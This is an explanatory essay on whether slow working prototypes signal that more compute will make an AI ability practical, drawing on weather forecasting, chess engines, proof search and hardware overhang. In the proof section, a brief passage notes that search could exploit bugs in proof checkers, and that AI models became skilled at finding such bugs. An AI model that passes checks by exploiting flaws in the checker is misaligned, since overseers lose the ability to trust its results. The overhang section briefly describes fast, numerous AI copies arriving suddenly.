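# Slow working prototypes as a signal that more compute will unlock an AI capability

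## What the argument says and how it can be tested

A slow working prototype is a running system that does a whole task correctly but takes too long, or costs too much, to be useful. People who forecast progress in artificial intelligence (AI) sometimes infer from such a system that the ideas are in place and only faster or cheaper computing is needed for everyday use. Some also infer that if no slow version exists, an essential idea is missing. Computer weather forecasting, or numerical weather prediction, is a good test of both inferences because it went from a hand calculation to a routine service in under forty years and its development is well documented.

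### From Richardson's forecast to routine ones

During the First World War, the English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson calculated a weather forecast by hand while serving with an ambulance unit in France. He divided the atmosphere into columns, turned the laws of fluid motion and heat into arithmetic on the pressures and winds in each column, and worked out how conditions at two points in central Europe would change in six hours. In *Weather Prediction by Numerical Process*, Richardson (1922) wrote that the work took "the best part of six weeks" and estimated that 64,000 people would have to calculate at once to keep up with the weather over the whole globe. The meteorologist Lynch, in *Richardson's Marvellous Forecast*, thinks the forecast took closer to two years. It was also badly wrong, predicting that surface pressure would rise by 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal sea-level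 pressure, on a day when the pressure hardly changed.

A faster computer would not have corrected this forecast. In *The origins of computer weather prediction and climate modeling*, Lynch (2007) reran the calculation on a modern computer with Richardson's equations, grid and starting data, and again got a pressure change of 145 hectopascals. The winds and pressures in the starting data were out of balance, so the equations generated huge spurious waves. After Lynch filtered the data to restore the balance, the same program predicted a change of less than one hectopascal. A longer run would also have become unstable, because Richardson's time step was too long for his grid. Courant, Friedrichs and Lewy showed in 1928 that calculations of this type have this limit.

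In March 1950 a team led by the meteorologist Jule Charney, working with the mathematician John von Neumann, used ENIAC, an early electronic computer that belonged to the US Army, to forecast the weather. Charney had simplified the equations to remove the troublesome fast waves, leaving a single equation for the large-scale flow at one level of the atmosphere. Lynch (2008), in *The ENIAC Forecasts*, describes 33 days and nights of work that used about 100,000 punched cards and produced four 24-hour forecasts, each of which took about 24 hours to compute. The team expected the next machine to need about half an hour, even with a finer grid. History of Information's *Jule Charney, Agnar Fjörtoff & John von Neumann Report the First Weather Forecast* quotes their hope that Richardson's dream of computing forecasts faster than the weather develops "may soon be realized". Two years later that machine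 produced the same forecast in five minutes. Charney said afterwards that the slowness had been "purely a technological problem".

Lynch reconstructed all four ENIAC forecasts and compared them with persistence, which assumes that tomorrow's chart will look like today's. Persistence had the lower average error in three of the four cases, though two of those margins were very small. On a score that measures pressure patterns rather than absolute values, the ENIAC forecasts did better in all four cases, and clearly better in three. So the program had some skill, and a faster ENIAC would have produced the same forecasts sooner.

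Numerical forecasting soon entered routine use but took longer to become useful. SMHI, the Swedish weather service, dates the world's first operational numerical forecast to 1954, on a Swedish computer called BESK. By mid-1955, a joint civilian and military unit in the United States was issuing numerical forecasts twice a day. According to *The History of Numerical Weather Prediction*, from the US oceans and atmosphere agency NOAA, these could not compete with forecasts drawn up by hand, and numerical forecasts reached a useful level of skill only around 1958. *Before 1955*, a history of atmospheric modelling, says that numerical methods took well over a decade to become more accurate than human forecasters. Forecasters in West Germany and the United States began routinely using equations of Richardson's fuller type only in 1966, and accuracy at the American centre improved at once.

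Later records allow a rough estimate of how much the extra computing improved forecasts. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) compared the errors in NOAA's temperature forecasts with the power of its computers, which grew nearly a trillion-fold between 1956 and 2017. With each tenfold increase in computing power, the error fell by about a third of a degree Fahrenheit. At that rate, reducing the error by a full degree takes about a thousand times more computing. The error in forecasts three days ahead fell from 5.8 degrees in 1972 to 3.0 in 2017. They also found that performance in chess and Go improved steadily as computing power multiplied.

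The correlation is very tight, but it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from computing, because satellites, equations and computers all improved over the same decades. Thompson and colleagues base their causal claim on NOAA's practice of testing, before it buys a larger computer, whether a longer run on the old one gives a better forecast. This is decent evidence that more computing helps, but it doesn't show that it would have helped as much with the methods of 1972.

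### The two forms of the inference

The positive form runs: a slow system does the task, so more compute will make the ability practical. (Compute means the number of arithmetic operations a system uses, or the hardware that performs them.) Charney's team reasoned this way in 1950. Part of the attraction is that a forecast becomes a sum. If a program takes *s* times too long, and the speed of available computers doubles every *d* years, then the wait is

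*d* × log₂ *s* years.

Going from 24 hours to five minutes is a 288-fold speed-up, or a little over eight doublings. At one doubling every 18 months, a common version of Moore's law, that would take about twelve years. Charney's team waited two, because the new machine also did away with the hand-sorting of cards that had taken up much of the time on ENIAC. The calculation correctly predicted a speed-up but overestimated the wait by a factor of six.

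The negative form of the argument is that nobody has even a slow version, so ideas are missing and more compute will not help. It is usually based on a view held by John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI research. McCarthy (2007), in *What is Artificial Intelligence?*, wrote that the computers of thirty years earlier were "fast enough if only we knew how to program them". In present-day terms, he believed in a very large hardware overhang, meaning that enough hardware exists for an ability but the method that would use it does not. He thought that when a program needs a great deal of computation to match a person, its designers don't understand the mechanisms that would do the job efficiently. He added that most AI researchers thought new fundamental ideas were necessary, and that for this reason nobody could predict when human-level AI would come.

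McCarthy's view that a computer from 1977 could have run an intelligent program is weaker than the negative inference. Even if he was right, people might still have needed far more compute than that to find the program. According to one reply to *Reasons compute may not drive AI capabilities growth*, a 2018 forum post, researchers are short of ideas if promising ones are rare but usually work, and short of compute if promising ideas are plentiful but mostly fail. In the second case, progress consists largely of running experiments to rule out the bad ideas. Someone who thinks most promising ideas fail can therefore agree with McCarthy about the hardware of the 1970s and still expect faster computers to bring the ability closer.

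### Three grades of prototype

"There is already a slow version" can describe very different situations. The strongest case is a slow working prototype, such as a home computer that correctly renders an animated film at one frame an hour. A faster machine would produce the same film sooner, so only the speed-up and its price are left to estimate.

A partial prototype is a running system that does the full task badly, or does only small cases of it, and improves measurably with more compute. One example is a dictation program that gets one word in five wrong, but fewer when it runs on a bigger machine. To forecast from a partial prototype, a forecaster needs a scaling curve, which plots performance against compute, usually with compute on a logarithmic axis. The forecaster also needs some reason to think the curve will keep its shape up to the level that matters, which is a much bigger assumption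 than any needed in the film example.

An unbounded solution is a procedure that would solve the task given unlimited computing power but that nobody has ever run at full size. For example, trying every possible password would eventually open any locked file, but for a long random password it would take longer than anyone can wait. The standard example in AI is Claude Shannon's exhaustive search of chess. An unbounded solution proves that the task is computable, but by itself it doesn't show when computers will be able to do the task in practice.

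People shift between these grades partly because the grade depends on how they describe the task. The 1950 ENIAC program was a slow working prototype if the task was to calculate one day of large-scale flow from a given equation, and Charney was right that only technology stood in the way. It was a partial and rather weak prototype if the task was to forecast the weather better than an experienced human. Richardson's scheme is harder to grade. As it stood in 1922, it would have failed with any number of calculators, though he thought it was an unbounded solution that lacked only its 64,000. Two people can therefore agree on every fact about a program, disagree about whether "a slow version exists", and make opposite forecasts.

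### Where the compute goes

Modern AI systems use compute for training, which produces the model once, and for inference, which is the work the finished model does on each task, including any longer reasoning or repeated attempts. A traditional weather model needs essentially no training compute but must run a full simulation for every forecast. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now also runs a system trained on past weather, which needs much more compute for training and much less for each forecast. ECMWF (2025) reports that the learned system produces forecasts more than ten times faster than the physics-based one and uses about a thousandth of the energy, although it still depends on physics-based methods for its starting data.

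This split weakens the negative inference. When a task needs a lot of inference compute, researchers can demonstrate a slow version by running the program and waiting. But if the task needs a lot of training compute, there may be no model to demonstrate until somebody pays for the training run. The absence of a prototype may then reflect a missing budget as easily as a missing idea. The same distinction matters for claims like McCarthy's. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives 75 percent odds that a single high-end retail graphics card of that year could run a human-level AI, once people knew how to build one and had spent a few years making it more efficient. That estimate doesn't cover the compute needed to train the system.

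Costs also fall with no change in hardware. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same performance for less compute, or better performance for the same compute. In a training-speed contest that the 2018 forum post describes, engineers cut the time to train an image classifier on one Google chip from twelve and a half hours to under three, through better software alone. Researchers often fold such gains into a single quantity:

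effective compute = efficiency gain × training compute.

If a new method needs a third of the compute, a laboratory can do on its existing hardware what would earlier have taken three times as much. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the training compute needed for a given level of ability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. The guess covers better training data as well as better algorithms, and its author calls the evidence behind it "pretty shoddy". Even if the fall were only twofold a year, it would be unsafe to assume that every slow program that became fast did so because of hardware.

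The contributions of methods and hardware also depend on each other. Epoch AI cites experiments in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needed 6.3 times less compute than an older design at a budget of 10¹⁵ operations, and 26 times less at a budget thirty times larger. A researcher with small machines would have seen a useful improvement but might have underestimated how much it would matter with more compute.

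### Scoring a case

Testing the inference against history requires separate answers to three questions: whether the ability arrived, whether it arrived when people expected, and whether the cause was more compute applied to the same method. For weather prediction, the answers depend on the prototype and the task.

| Prototype and task | Did it arrive? | When? | By the same method? |
|---|---|---|---|
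| ENIAC, 1950: compute the large-scale flow faster than the weather moves | Yes | Within two years | Yes |
| ENIAC, 1950: forecast more accurately than people do | Yes | Well over a decade after routine US forecasts began | Partly; fuller equations and more observations came in |
| Richardson, 1922: forecast from the fuller equations in time to be useful | Yes | 1966 | Partly; the same type of equations, with balanced starting data and stable time steps |

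A case is a hit if a prototype existed and more compute for its method produced the ability. It is a false alarm if a prototype existed but more compute for its method did not produce the ability, even if another method did. It is a miss if the ability arrived without an earlier prototype. The top row of the table is clearly a hit. The other two rows are hits if "same method" is read loosely and false alarms if it is read strictly, so the scorer should choose a reading beforehand.

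The best method can also change after an earlier one has succeeded. By 2025 the learned system at the European weather centre (ECMWF) had errors 5 to 15 percent lower than the physics-based model for most variables, though at a coarser resolution, according to the centre's *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. The earlier success still counts as a hit because useful forecasts already existed, but someone who looked only at today's best system could credit the wrong method.

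A list of famous successes can't show how often the positive form of the argument holds. The success rate is the number of hits divided by the total number of hits and false alarms, and false alarms rarely become famous. Suppose a historian collects nine prototypes that more compute turned into useful systems. The success rate is 90 percent if one other prototype stalled and 10 percent if 81 others did, but the historian's list is the same in both cases. Searching backwards from a success makes the problem worse, because almost any ability has some crude predecessor that looks like a prototype in hindsight.

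To test the negative form, we instead count how many of the abilities that had no prototype at some date arrived soon afterwards anyway. A fair sample for either form starts from a fixed date, includes every system or every task of some kind, and follows them all to a deadline. If the deadline is too early, the test can count an eventual success as a failure, as it would have if someone had scored Richardson's scheme in 1940.

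## Theory: when a faster computer can make a slow method practical

### The waiting time

Suppose a program does a task correctly but costs a thousand times what anyone will pay. Write *G* for the factor by which the cost has to fall (here 1,000) and *g* for the factor by which it falls each year. After *t* years the cost has fallen by a factor of *g*ᵗ, so the program becomes affordable when *g*ᵗ = *G*. Taking logarithms gives

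*t* = ln *G* / ln *g* years.

If the cost halves every year, *g* is 2 and the wait is about ten years. If it falls tenfold every year, the wait is three years. If speed doubles every 18 months, *g* is about 1.6 and the wait is fifteen years. The same calculation gave twelve years for ENIAC's speed-up, but it used a doubling time instead of a yearly factor.

Errors in *G* change the estimated wait fairly little. If the program is 10,000 times too expensive rather than 1,000, the wait grows by a little over three years when costs halve annually, and by one year when they fall tenfold. Errors in *g* matter more. Epoch AI's range for the yearly fall in training compute is twofold to fiftyfold, so closing a thousandfold gap could take anywhere from ten years to less than two. Averaging the growth rates before using the formula also gives the wrong wait. If *g* is equally likely to be 2 or 10,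 the average wait is six and a half years, but the formula gives less than four for the average rate of 6.

The formula also assumes that *g* stays constant. If the cost halves every year for five years and then falls by a factor of only 1.2 a year, the thousandfold reduction takes 24 years instead of ten. If progress instead starts at one halving a year and slows smoothly, with its pace halving every five years, the total reduction never exceeds a factor of about 150, so the program always remains too expensive even though its cost falls every year.

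Better hardware and better methods both contribute to *g*, and their contributions multiply. *Computing Overhang*, an article on the forum LessWrong, cites a 2010 report to the US president about a standard production-planning problem. Between 1988 and 2003, computers became about 43 million times faster at solving it. Faster machines accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000. The slow program was a good sign that a fast one would come, but a forecaster in 1988 who correctly predicted the hardware gains and ignored better algorithms would have expected the speed-up to take 38 years instead of 15.

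Cost and running time can have different values of *G*. Renting a thousand machines can sometimes give an answer sooner for the same total price, but only if the job divides into pieces that can run in parallel. If a tenth of the work has to run in sequence, adding machines can't make the program more than ten times faster.

### Problems that get harder as they get bigger

So far the task has stayed the same size. A partial prototype often handles only small cases, and then the forecaster wants to know how much larger a case next year's computer will manage. If each further step of the problem multiplies the work by *b*, then *n* further steps multiply it by *b*ⁿ. A year's growth of *g* in computing therefore adds only

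ln *g* / ln *b* steps.

The work grows exponentially with the size of the problem, because each further step multiplies it by *b*. If *b* = 1,000 and computing power doubles every year, it takes about ten years for computers to become fast enough to handle one more step in the same running time.

For other methods, the work grows as a power of the problem's size. Weather models are roughly like this. Halving the horizontal distance between grid points quadruples the number of columns of air, and the Courant–Friedrichs–Lewy limit requires halving the time step too, so the work goes up eightfold. When work grows as the *k*th power of the size, a computer *g* times faster can handle a problem *g*^(1/*k*) times larger in the same time. For the weather model *k* is 3, so if computer speed doubles every year, the grid can become twice as fine every three years.

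The gap between these kinds of growth becomes enormous over a few decades. The table starts with four methods that can each barely handle a problem of size 20, and assumes that computing power then doubles every year for thirty years, an increase of about a billionfold.

| How the work grows | Largest problem after 30 years |
|---|---|
| In proportion to size | About 21 billion |
| As the cube of size | About 20,000 |
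| Doubles with each step | 50 |
| Multiplies by 1,000 with each step | 23 |

Some abilities can seem permanently out of reach, even as computers get faster. The writer Ramez Naam made an argument like this about chemistry. Computers deliver trillions of times more calculation per dollar than in the 1950s, yet modelling molecules is still hard because the work grows so steeply with the size of the molecule. Naam expected designing more intelligent machines to be difficult in a similar way.

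*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay written partly in reply to Naam, points out that results about exponential running time usually concern exact answers to the worst possible cases. One example is the travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. There are about 6 × 10¹⁶ possible routes through 20 cities, and checking them all at a billion a second would take around two years. Adding one more city raises that to nearly forty years. Yet solvers have found the exact shortest tour for a case with 85,900 cities. By 2007 they had also found a tour of 1,904,711 places around the world whose length was within 0.05 percent of the shortest possible.

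These solvers rule out most routes without checking them, and for the largest problems they accept a route very slightly longer than the shortest one. The essay lists other ways to avoid a steep rise in computation, such as specialising the program for the data it will process, or changing the task. A warehouse robot that navigates badly can do its job if somebody puts barcodes on the floor. Chemists do something similar when they replace the exact physics with approximations that need less computation. So a large *b* is a strong reason to doubt that the same program will scale up, but only a weak reason to doubt that computers will gain the ability.

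### Perfect chess, on paper

*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure that dictates a move in any chess position. Edgar Allan Poe had argued in 1836 that no machine could play chess, because each line of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position dictates the next move. In Shannon's procedure, the machine considers every legal move, every reply to each of those, and so on to the end of every possible game, then works backwards. A position is won for the player to move if at least one move leads to a position lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position won for the opponent. Any other position is a draw. The procedure must finish because the rules force every game to end eventually.

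Nobody has ever run it from the opening position. Shannon reckoned on about 30 legal moves in a typical position, which gives about a thousand possibilities for one move by each side and 10¹²⁰ variations for a game of forty moves. At one variation per microsecond, he wrote, the machine would need over 10⁹⁰ years to choose its first move. (That was generous: his figures actually give about 10¹⁰⁶.)

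The waiting-time formula gives a meaningless date here. To choose a move in a couple of minutes, the machine would have to be about 10¹¹² times faster, which at one doubling a year would take some 370 years, until around 2320. But a machine that fast would examine about 10¹¹⁸ variations a second, and the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. The growth factor *g* would have fallen to 1 long before then.

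The estimate of how much computing is needed also depends heavily on which unbounded solution the forecaster picks. Shannon mentioned another, a dictionary that lists the right move for every possible position. He estimated that there are about 10⁴³ positions, so the dictionary would give the same perfect play with far fewer entries than the search has variations. Programmers have since compiled such tables for every ending with up to seven pieces by working backwards from checkmate, but a full game starts with 32. For the game of Nim, in which players take matches from piles, a shortcut makes both search and dictionary unnecessary. The player writes the size of each pile in binary, one under another, and counts the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move is losing. About a decade before Shannon's paper, Westinghouse exhibited a machine that played Nim perfectly.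 Someone who knew only the exhaustive method for Nim would have badly overestimated how much computing the game needed.

An unbounded solution is useful mainly as evidence that a problem is well posed. Shannon's search showed that a best move exists and that a mechanical procedure can find it, which answers Poe's objection. If nobody can write a program for a task even with unlimited computing power, then people don't yet understand what the task involves. "Choose the move with the greatest goodness" fails this test unless it comes with a way to calculate goodness. Passing the test doesn't show how far away a practical method is.

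Shannon called perfect chess play "quite impractical" and, without waiting for faster hardware, described a program that would look a few moves ahead and then estimate who was winning. The estimate came from a rough formula that counted a queen as nine pawns and a rook as five, with small adjustments for weak pawns and freedom of movement. Searching every variation three moves deep for each side would require about a billion estimates, which would take more than 16 minutes a move at one microsecond per estimate.

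Shannon wrote that such a machine would be "both slow and a weak player". Fixing the weakness would take far more computing power than fixing the slowness. Three annual doublings would make the machine eight times faster and bring the time down to about two minutes a move. Each further move of depth multiplies the work by a thousand, so looking six moves ahead instead of three would take thirty annual doublings.

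Shannon therefore wanted the program to choose which variations to follow. He cited an experiment in which a chess master, thinking aloud, considered only 44 positions before deciding on a move. Because the number of positions grows a thousandfold with every move, "a little selection goes a long way". Later programmers found a way to select without losing accuracy. In alpha-beta pruning, the program stops examining a move as soon as it finds one reply that makes the move worse than an alternative it already has. At best, this reduces the number of positions to about its square root. Looking one move further then multiplies the work by about 32 instead of 1,000, so a computer whose speed doubles every year can do it after five years instead of ten. Deep Blue defeated the world champion 47 years after Shannon's paper, and getting there took several more ideas of this kind.

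### Listing proofs and learning to find them

Mathematical proof also has an unbounded solution. A formal proof is a finite string of symbols, and a computer can check whether each step follows from the ones before. So a program can list all strings in order of length, check each one, and stop at the first that proves the statement. It will find a proof if one exists and otherwise run forever. Newell, Shaw and Simon, who wrote one of the first theorem-proving programs in the 1950s, called this the British Museum algorithm, after the idea that monkeys with typewriters would eventually reproduce all the museum's books.

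Faster computers never made it useful to search for proofs by listing every string of symbols. With an alphabet of 100 symbols, each extra character multiplies the work by 100, so thirty years of annual doubling in computer speed would add four characters to the longest proof the method could find. Listing only legal steps of reasoning lowers this multiplier, *b*, but the work still grows exponentially.

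Language models trained on mathematics instead learn which steps tend to be useful, propose those, and build on the ones that pass a check. Such systems have now solved several famous open problems. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points at which a certain function equals zero, apart from a well-understood set, lie on a single line. This limits how irregularly the prime numbers can be spread. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) also reports that OpenAI had released a solution to another famous problem, about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, in September.

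The Riemann proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language whose software checks every step. A day after the proof's release, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct. Volunteers had confirmed that the code proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and run the proof through several independent checkers. Two of these checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false result.

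Listing possible proofs could not have found one this long. Even with only two choices per line, each line would have doubled the work, so the search would have taken 17 million years to become practical if computer speed doubled every year. A shorter proof may exist, but it would have to be extremely short for listing to find it.

Checking the hypothesis case by case is a different use of brute force, and it fails for a different reason, which is that there are infinitely many zeros to check. A week before the proof appeared, theHigherGeometer (2026), posting on a social network for mathematicians, quoted a project that had verified in Lean all the relevant zeros up to a height of 10⁸. The check took 240 million lines of code and over 240,000 processor-hours, or about 27 years on a single processor. A faster computer could go higher, and someone who tracked the verified height from year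 to year would have seen a smooth scaling curve, but this progress would never have led to a proof.

A forecast based on listing proofs would be a false alarm by the three questions, because the ability arrived but more compute for that method played no part. Hardware still mattered, since training a language model takes an enormous amount of computing, but that method did not exist in the 1950s. The work also needed sustained expert guidance. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, relays a contrast that *Quanta Magazine* drew between Alpöge's months of repeated, expert-guided work with Claude and the 377 results that OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. The timing also surprised people. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that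 a week earlier forecasters had still expected a proof around 2035.

Listing and learned search both need a check for success that is reliable and takes little compute. If the checker has a bug, a powerful search may find the bug instead of a proof. Breitner, who wrote one of the checkers used on the Riemann proof, recalls in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026, although he had not seen a model exploit one unless somebody asked it to. Many tasks have no checker of this kind, and trying more candidates on them may only produce more answers that nobody can sort into right and wrong.

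### Hardware overhang

Proof-finding also raises the question of how much computing power is already available when a new method arrives. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* describes a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time somebody develops the software. People use the term loosely, though. The forum post *Taboo "compute overhang"* reports that its author's friends gave different definitions when asked, and advises people to avoid the term or define it whenever they use it. This section uses the term as the previous one did, to mean that the hardware for an ability exists but the method doesn't.

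Solving the waiting-time formula for computing power instead of time gives the size of an overhang. If affordable hardware becomes good enough *T* years before anyone finds the method, the first working program starts with *g*ᵀ times the computing power it needs. If computing power doubles every 18 months and the delay is fifteen years, *g*ᵀ is about a thousand. The owner could run a thousand copies, or perhaps one copy a thousand times faster.

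Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, used this idea to examine a popular argument for human-level AI before 2060, which says that cheap computers will exceed the power of the human brain within a few decades and that the software will follow within another two decades. The roboticist Hans Moravec, a leading proponent of this sort of reasoning, argued in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends to improve at the pace at which researchers get faster machines. He expected cheap machines with enough power in the 2020s.

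Shulman and Sandberg doubted that better hardware would lead so reliably to better software. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their talk, Sandberg (2010) noted that hardware capacity had grown a billionfold since 1970 and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, without a comparable improvement in machine intelligence. Better hardware had helped in chess, computer vision and some other fields, but better software often brought larger gains. He suggested that progress might depend on rare insights and on experiments that have to be done in sequence, so ten thousand researchers working for a year probably can't do what a thousand could do in ten years.

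If hardware is the limit, researchers build the first human-level AI as soon as they can barely afford to run it. There is little spare computing power for extra copies, and the system's influence can grow only about as fast as new hardware arrives. Slow, expensive versions come before fast ones, so people get some warning. If software is the limit, hardware keeps improving until someone finds the missing idea, and the first version may already be fast, cheap and easy to copy. *Why We Need Friendly AI* (2014) describes an extreme case in which copies soon outnumber humans and think thousands or millions of times faster. Sandberg concluded that human-level AI would bring gradual change if it came early and sudden change if it came late, and that it was hard to argue coherently for a late but gradual arrival.

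The absence of a slow prototype doesn't show that a capability is far off. It may mean that an idea is missing, but no formula predicts how long an idea will take to arrive. If software is the limit, a fast version can appear without a slow one before it.

The distinction is less clear for systems that learn, because training them takes far more computation than running them. Suppose a developer spends 10²⁶ operations over 100 days to train a model, and each running copy needs 10¹⁵ operations a second. When training ends, the same machines can run more than 11,000 copies. Hardware determined when this model could exist, as Moravec would have expected, yet there is a large overhang on its first day of use. Any warning has to come from smaller, weaker models, because the full-strength model never exists in a slow form.

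### The slope of the curve

For a partial prototype, then, the forecaster needs the slope of the scaling curve. Suppose performance improves by *m* points with every tenfold increase in compute, and the system is still Δ points short of being useful. The compute required has to grow by a factor of *G* = 10^(Δ/*m*), and the waiting-time formula becomes

*t* = Δ / (*m* × log₁₀ *g*) years.

A modest error in the slope can change *G* a hundredfold. Thompson and colleagues found that weather forecasts improve by a third of a degree for each tenfold increase in computing power. At that rate, *G* for a full degree is 1,000, and the wait is ten years if computing power doubles annually. If the slope were a fifth of a degree, *G* would be 100,000 and the wait nearly seventeen years.

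A forum *Summary* of the philosopher David Thorstad's paper *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* emphasises that performance usually rises slowly with computing power. In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains. Thorstad takes this as evidence against runaway growth in machine intelligence. Steady linear gains are still fairly helpful to someone who only wants to know when a slow program will become useful, because they make the date calculable. Equal gains in accuracy can also differ in usefulness. An extra half degree may be worth very little to a farmer until it makes the forecast accurate enough to rely on.

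The formula works only while the line stays straight. The line flattens when the remaining errors come from something that more computing doesn't reduce, as Richardson's came from unbalanced starting data and some of ENIAC's from treating the atmosphere as a single layer. A forecaster can sometimes check this at little expense by running the existing program on a few cases with ten and then a hundred times the usual compute, much as NOAA tries longer runs on its old computer before it buys a new one. If the results stop improving between the two runs and the program still isn't good enough, the formula can't give a date, whatever the value of *g*. If they keep improving, the line probably stays straight a little way beyond the hundredfold run, but a forecast that needs another factor of a million is mostly guesswork.

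## Historical record: chess and Go

From the 1970s, chess programmers had a scaling curve that stayed nearly straight for years at a time. The engineer Feng-hsiung Hsu used it to plan Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Ten years later, he applied the same reasoning to Go. A champion-level Go program arrived before his deadline, but it used a different method from the one he had proposed.

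### Look-ahead and evaluation

Deep Blue and its predecessors followed Shannon's plan of looking some way ahead and then, at the end of each line of play, estimating who is winning with a formula called an evaluation function. Programmers measure the look-ahead in plies, where one ply is one move by one player. *A Grandmaster Chess Machine* (Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues, 1990) puts the number of moves in a typical position at about 38. Each extra ply therefore multiplies the number of positions by about 38, or by about six with alpha-beta pruning.

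Search and evaluation can partly replace each other. A program that searched to the end of every game would not need to evaluate unfinished positions, and one that evaluated positions perfectly would only need to look one ply ahead. Deep Blue relied heavily on search. It evaluated about 200 million positions a second, though Hsu thought its evaluation of a single position was probably no better than a middling amateur's.

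A chess program that stops searching at a fixed depth can misjudge a position in the middle of an exchange. If it stops at the eighth ply, just after winning a knight for a pawn, and the opponent can take a piece back on the ninth, the program is playing for a gain that doesn't exist. Programmers fixed this with quiescence search, which follows captures past the normal limit until the position settles. *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips* (Hsu, 1999) cites an early measurement in which a program with quiescence search played as well as one without it that looked four plies deeper. Four more plies can multiply the work by a thousand, whereas quiescence search usually multiplies it by two to four, so it had the same benefit as up to several hundred times more computing.

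### A nearly straight line

Chess players measure strength by Elo rating, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts the result of a game. If one player is *D* points ahead, that player's expected share of the points is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*D*/400)).

A lead of 200 points gives about 76 percent, and a lead of 400 gives about 91 percent.

Until the late 1970s, most chess programmers tried to make the computer consider only sensible moves, as Shannon had recommended. In IEEE Spectrum's *Cracking Go* (2007), Hsu writes that this approach never got a program beyond the level of an ordinary club player. David Slate and Larry Atkin of Northwestern University instead had their Chess 4.x programs examine every legal move to a certain depth. They believed their program played at a rating of about 1400 to 1600. When they moved it to a supercomputer, it won a tournament among players rated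 1800 to 2000.

This is better evidence about compute than anything in the weather records, because the program stayed the same and only the computer changed. The evidence comes from a single tournament, but later measurements agreed with it. A program that searched every move gained between 200 and 300 rating points when it looked one ply deeper. Chess 4.x was thus a partial prototype. It played complete games, though not very well, and faster hardware improved it by a fairly predictable amount.

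Hsu wrote that this almost linear relationship "first made me believe chess could be solved", and by "solved" he meant beating the world champion. As a graduate student at Carnegie Mellon University, he designed a chip that generated chess moves, and he and three fellow students built the machine Deep Thought around it. In 1988 Deep Thought beat Bent Larsen, a former contender for the world title, in a tournament. Kasparov had said ten months earlier that no computer would beat a grandmaster before 2000.

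By 1990 Deep Thought was playing at a little over 2600 points and searching 750,000 positions a second. Hsu and colleagues planned a successor that would search about a billion, more than a thousand times as many. If each ply multiplies the work by six, a thousandfold speed-up buys

ln 1,000 / ln 6 ≈ 3.9 plies.

At 200 points a ply, that comes to about 800 points, so they forecast a rating of 3400, some 500 points above Kasparov's best. They thought speed alone would let the machine mount a serious challenge, and that with other planned improvements it would win, "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov conceded that a machine this fast might beat most grandmasters, but "not Karpov and me!"

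### How far speed explains Deep Blue

Deep Blue won in 1997, five years after the earliest date its builders had given. It was also slower than planned. Its 480 chips could in theory search a billion positions a second, but it sustained about 200 million, still around 270 times Deep Thought's speed. By the same arithmetic, that speedup is worth just over three plies.

The team later also thought it needed three more plies. In a history of the project, Hsu and Campbell put Kasparov about 350 rating points above Deep Thought in 1989 and added 200 because he had studied the machine's games. They estimated that closing the 550-point gap would take three more plies, if the gain per ply held up. *Deep Blue chip talk* (Fotland, 1998), a listener's notes on a lecture by Hsu, gives matching figures of 10 plies for Deep Thought and 13 to beat Kasparov. On this calculation, the straight line was a very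 good guide to the hardware needed.

But the Deep Blue team changed much more than the speed between its two matches against Kasparov. In the first, in 1996, an earlier version of Deep Blue was level after four games. Kasparov then worked out its weaknesses and easily won the last two. "Computation speed alone apparently didn't suffice," Hsu wrote. For the rematch, he put as much chess knowledge as possible onto the chip and treated speed as secondary. The team could have made the system two to four times faster with more work on the software but spent the time on chess knowledge instead. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) also attribute the program's success to deeper searches of critical lines, a more complex evaluation function and a database of grandmaster games.

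Chess counts as a successful prediction if "the same method" means search plus evaluation, though the ability arrived a few years late. Under a stricter definition the case is unclear, because nobody knows whether a plain 1970s-style program running at Deep Blue's speed would have beaten Kasparov. Pure brute force had stopped winning computer tournaments by 1987, when a machine that searched further ahead in forced lines beat the reigning computer champion.

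The date of arrival also depends on how the ability is defined. Deep Blue was a single machine that won a single match. IEEE Spectrum's *Rise of the Machines* (2005) reported that chess computers in general were only then starting to gain an advantage over grandmasters.

### The dispute over a slow stage

Chess 4.x was fast enough to play in tournaments but not strong enough to beat masters. A slow working prototype of champion-level chess would instead have played as well as Kasparov but taken days or weeks over each move.

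Alan Turing's early chess procedure was a slow working prototype, but only of weak play. He devised it in the early 1950s and worked out its moves by hand because no available computer could run it. According to Thompson and colleagues, each move took him 15 to 30 minutes, and the procedure looked only two moves ahead. A computer of 2017 could do the same calculation in under five milliseconds, at least 180,000 times faster, but it would choose the same weak moves.

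In a 2024 forum discussion, commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (Erdil, 2024), a post about how to compare the speed of AI systems with that of human thought, debated whether a slow but strong chess program had ever existed. One commenter claimed that whenever people have managed to get AI to do a task at all, it has done the task far faster than humans. If that were generally true, there would be almost no slow systems with human-level ability, and so little basis for inferring from a slow prototype that more compute will unlock a capability.

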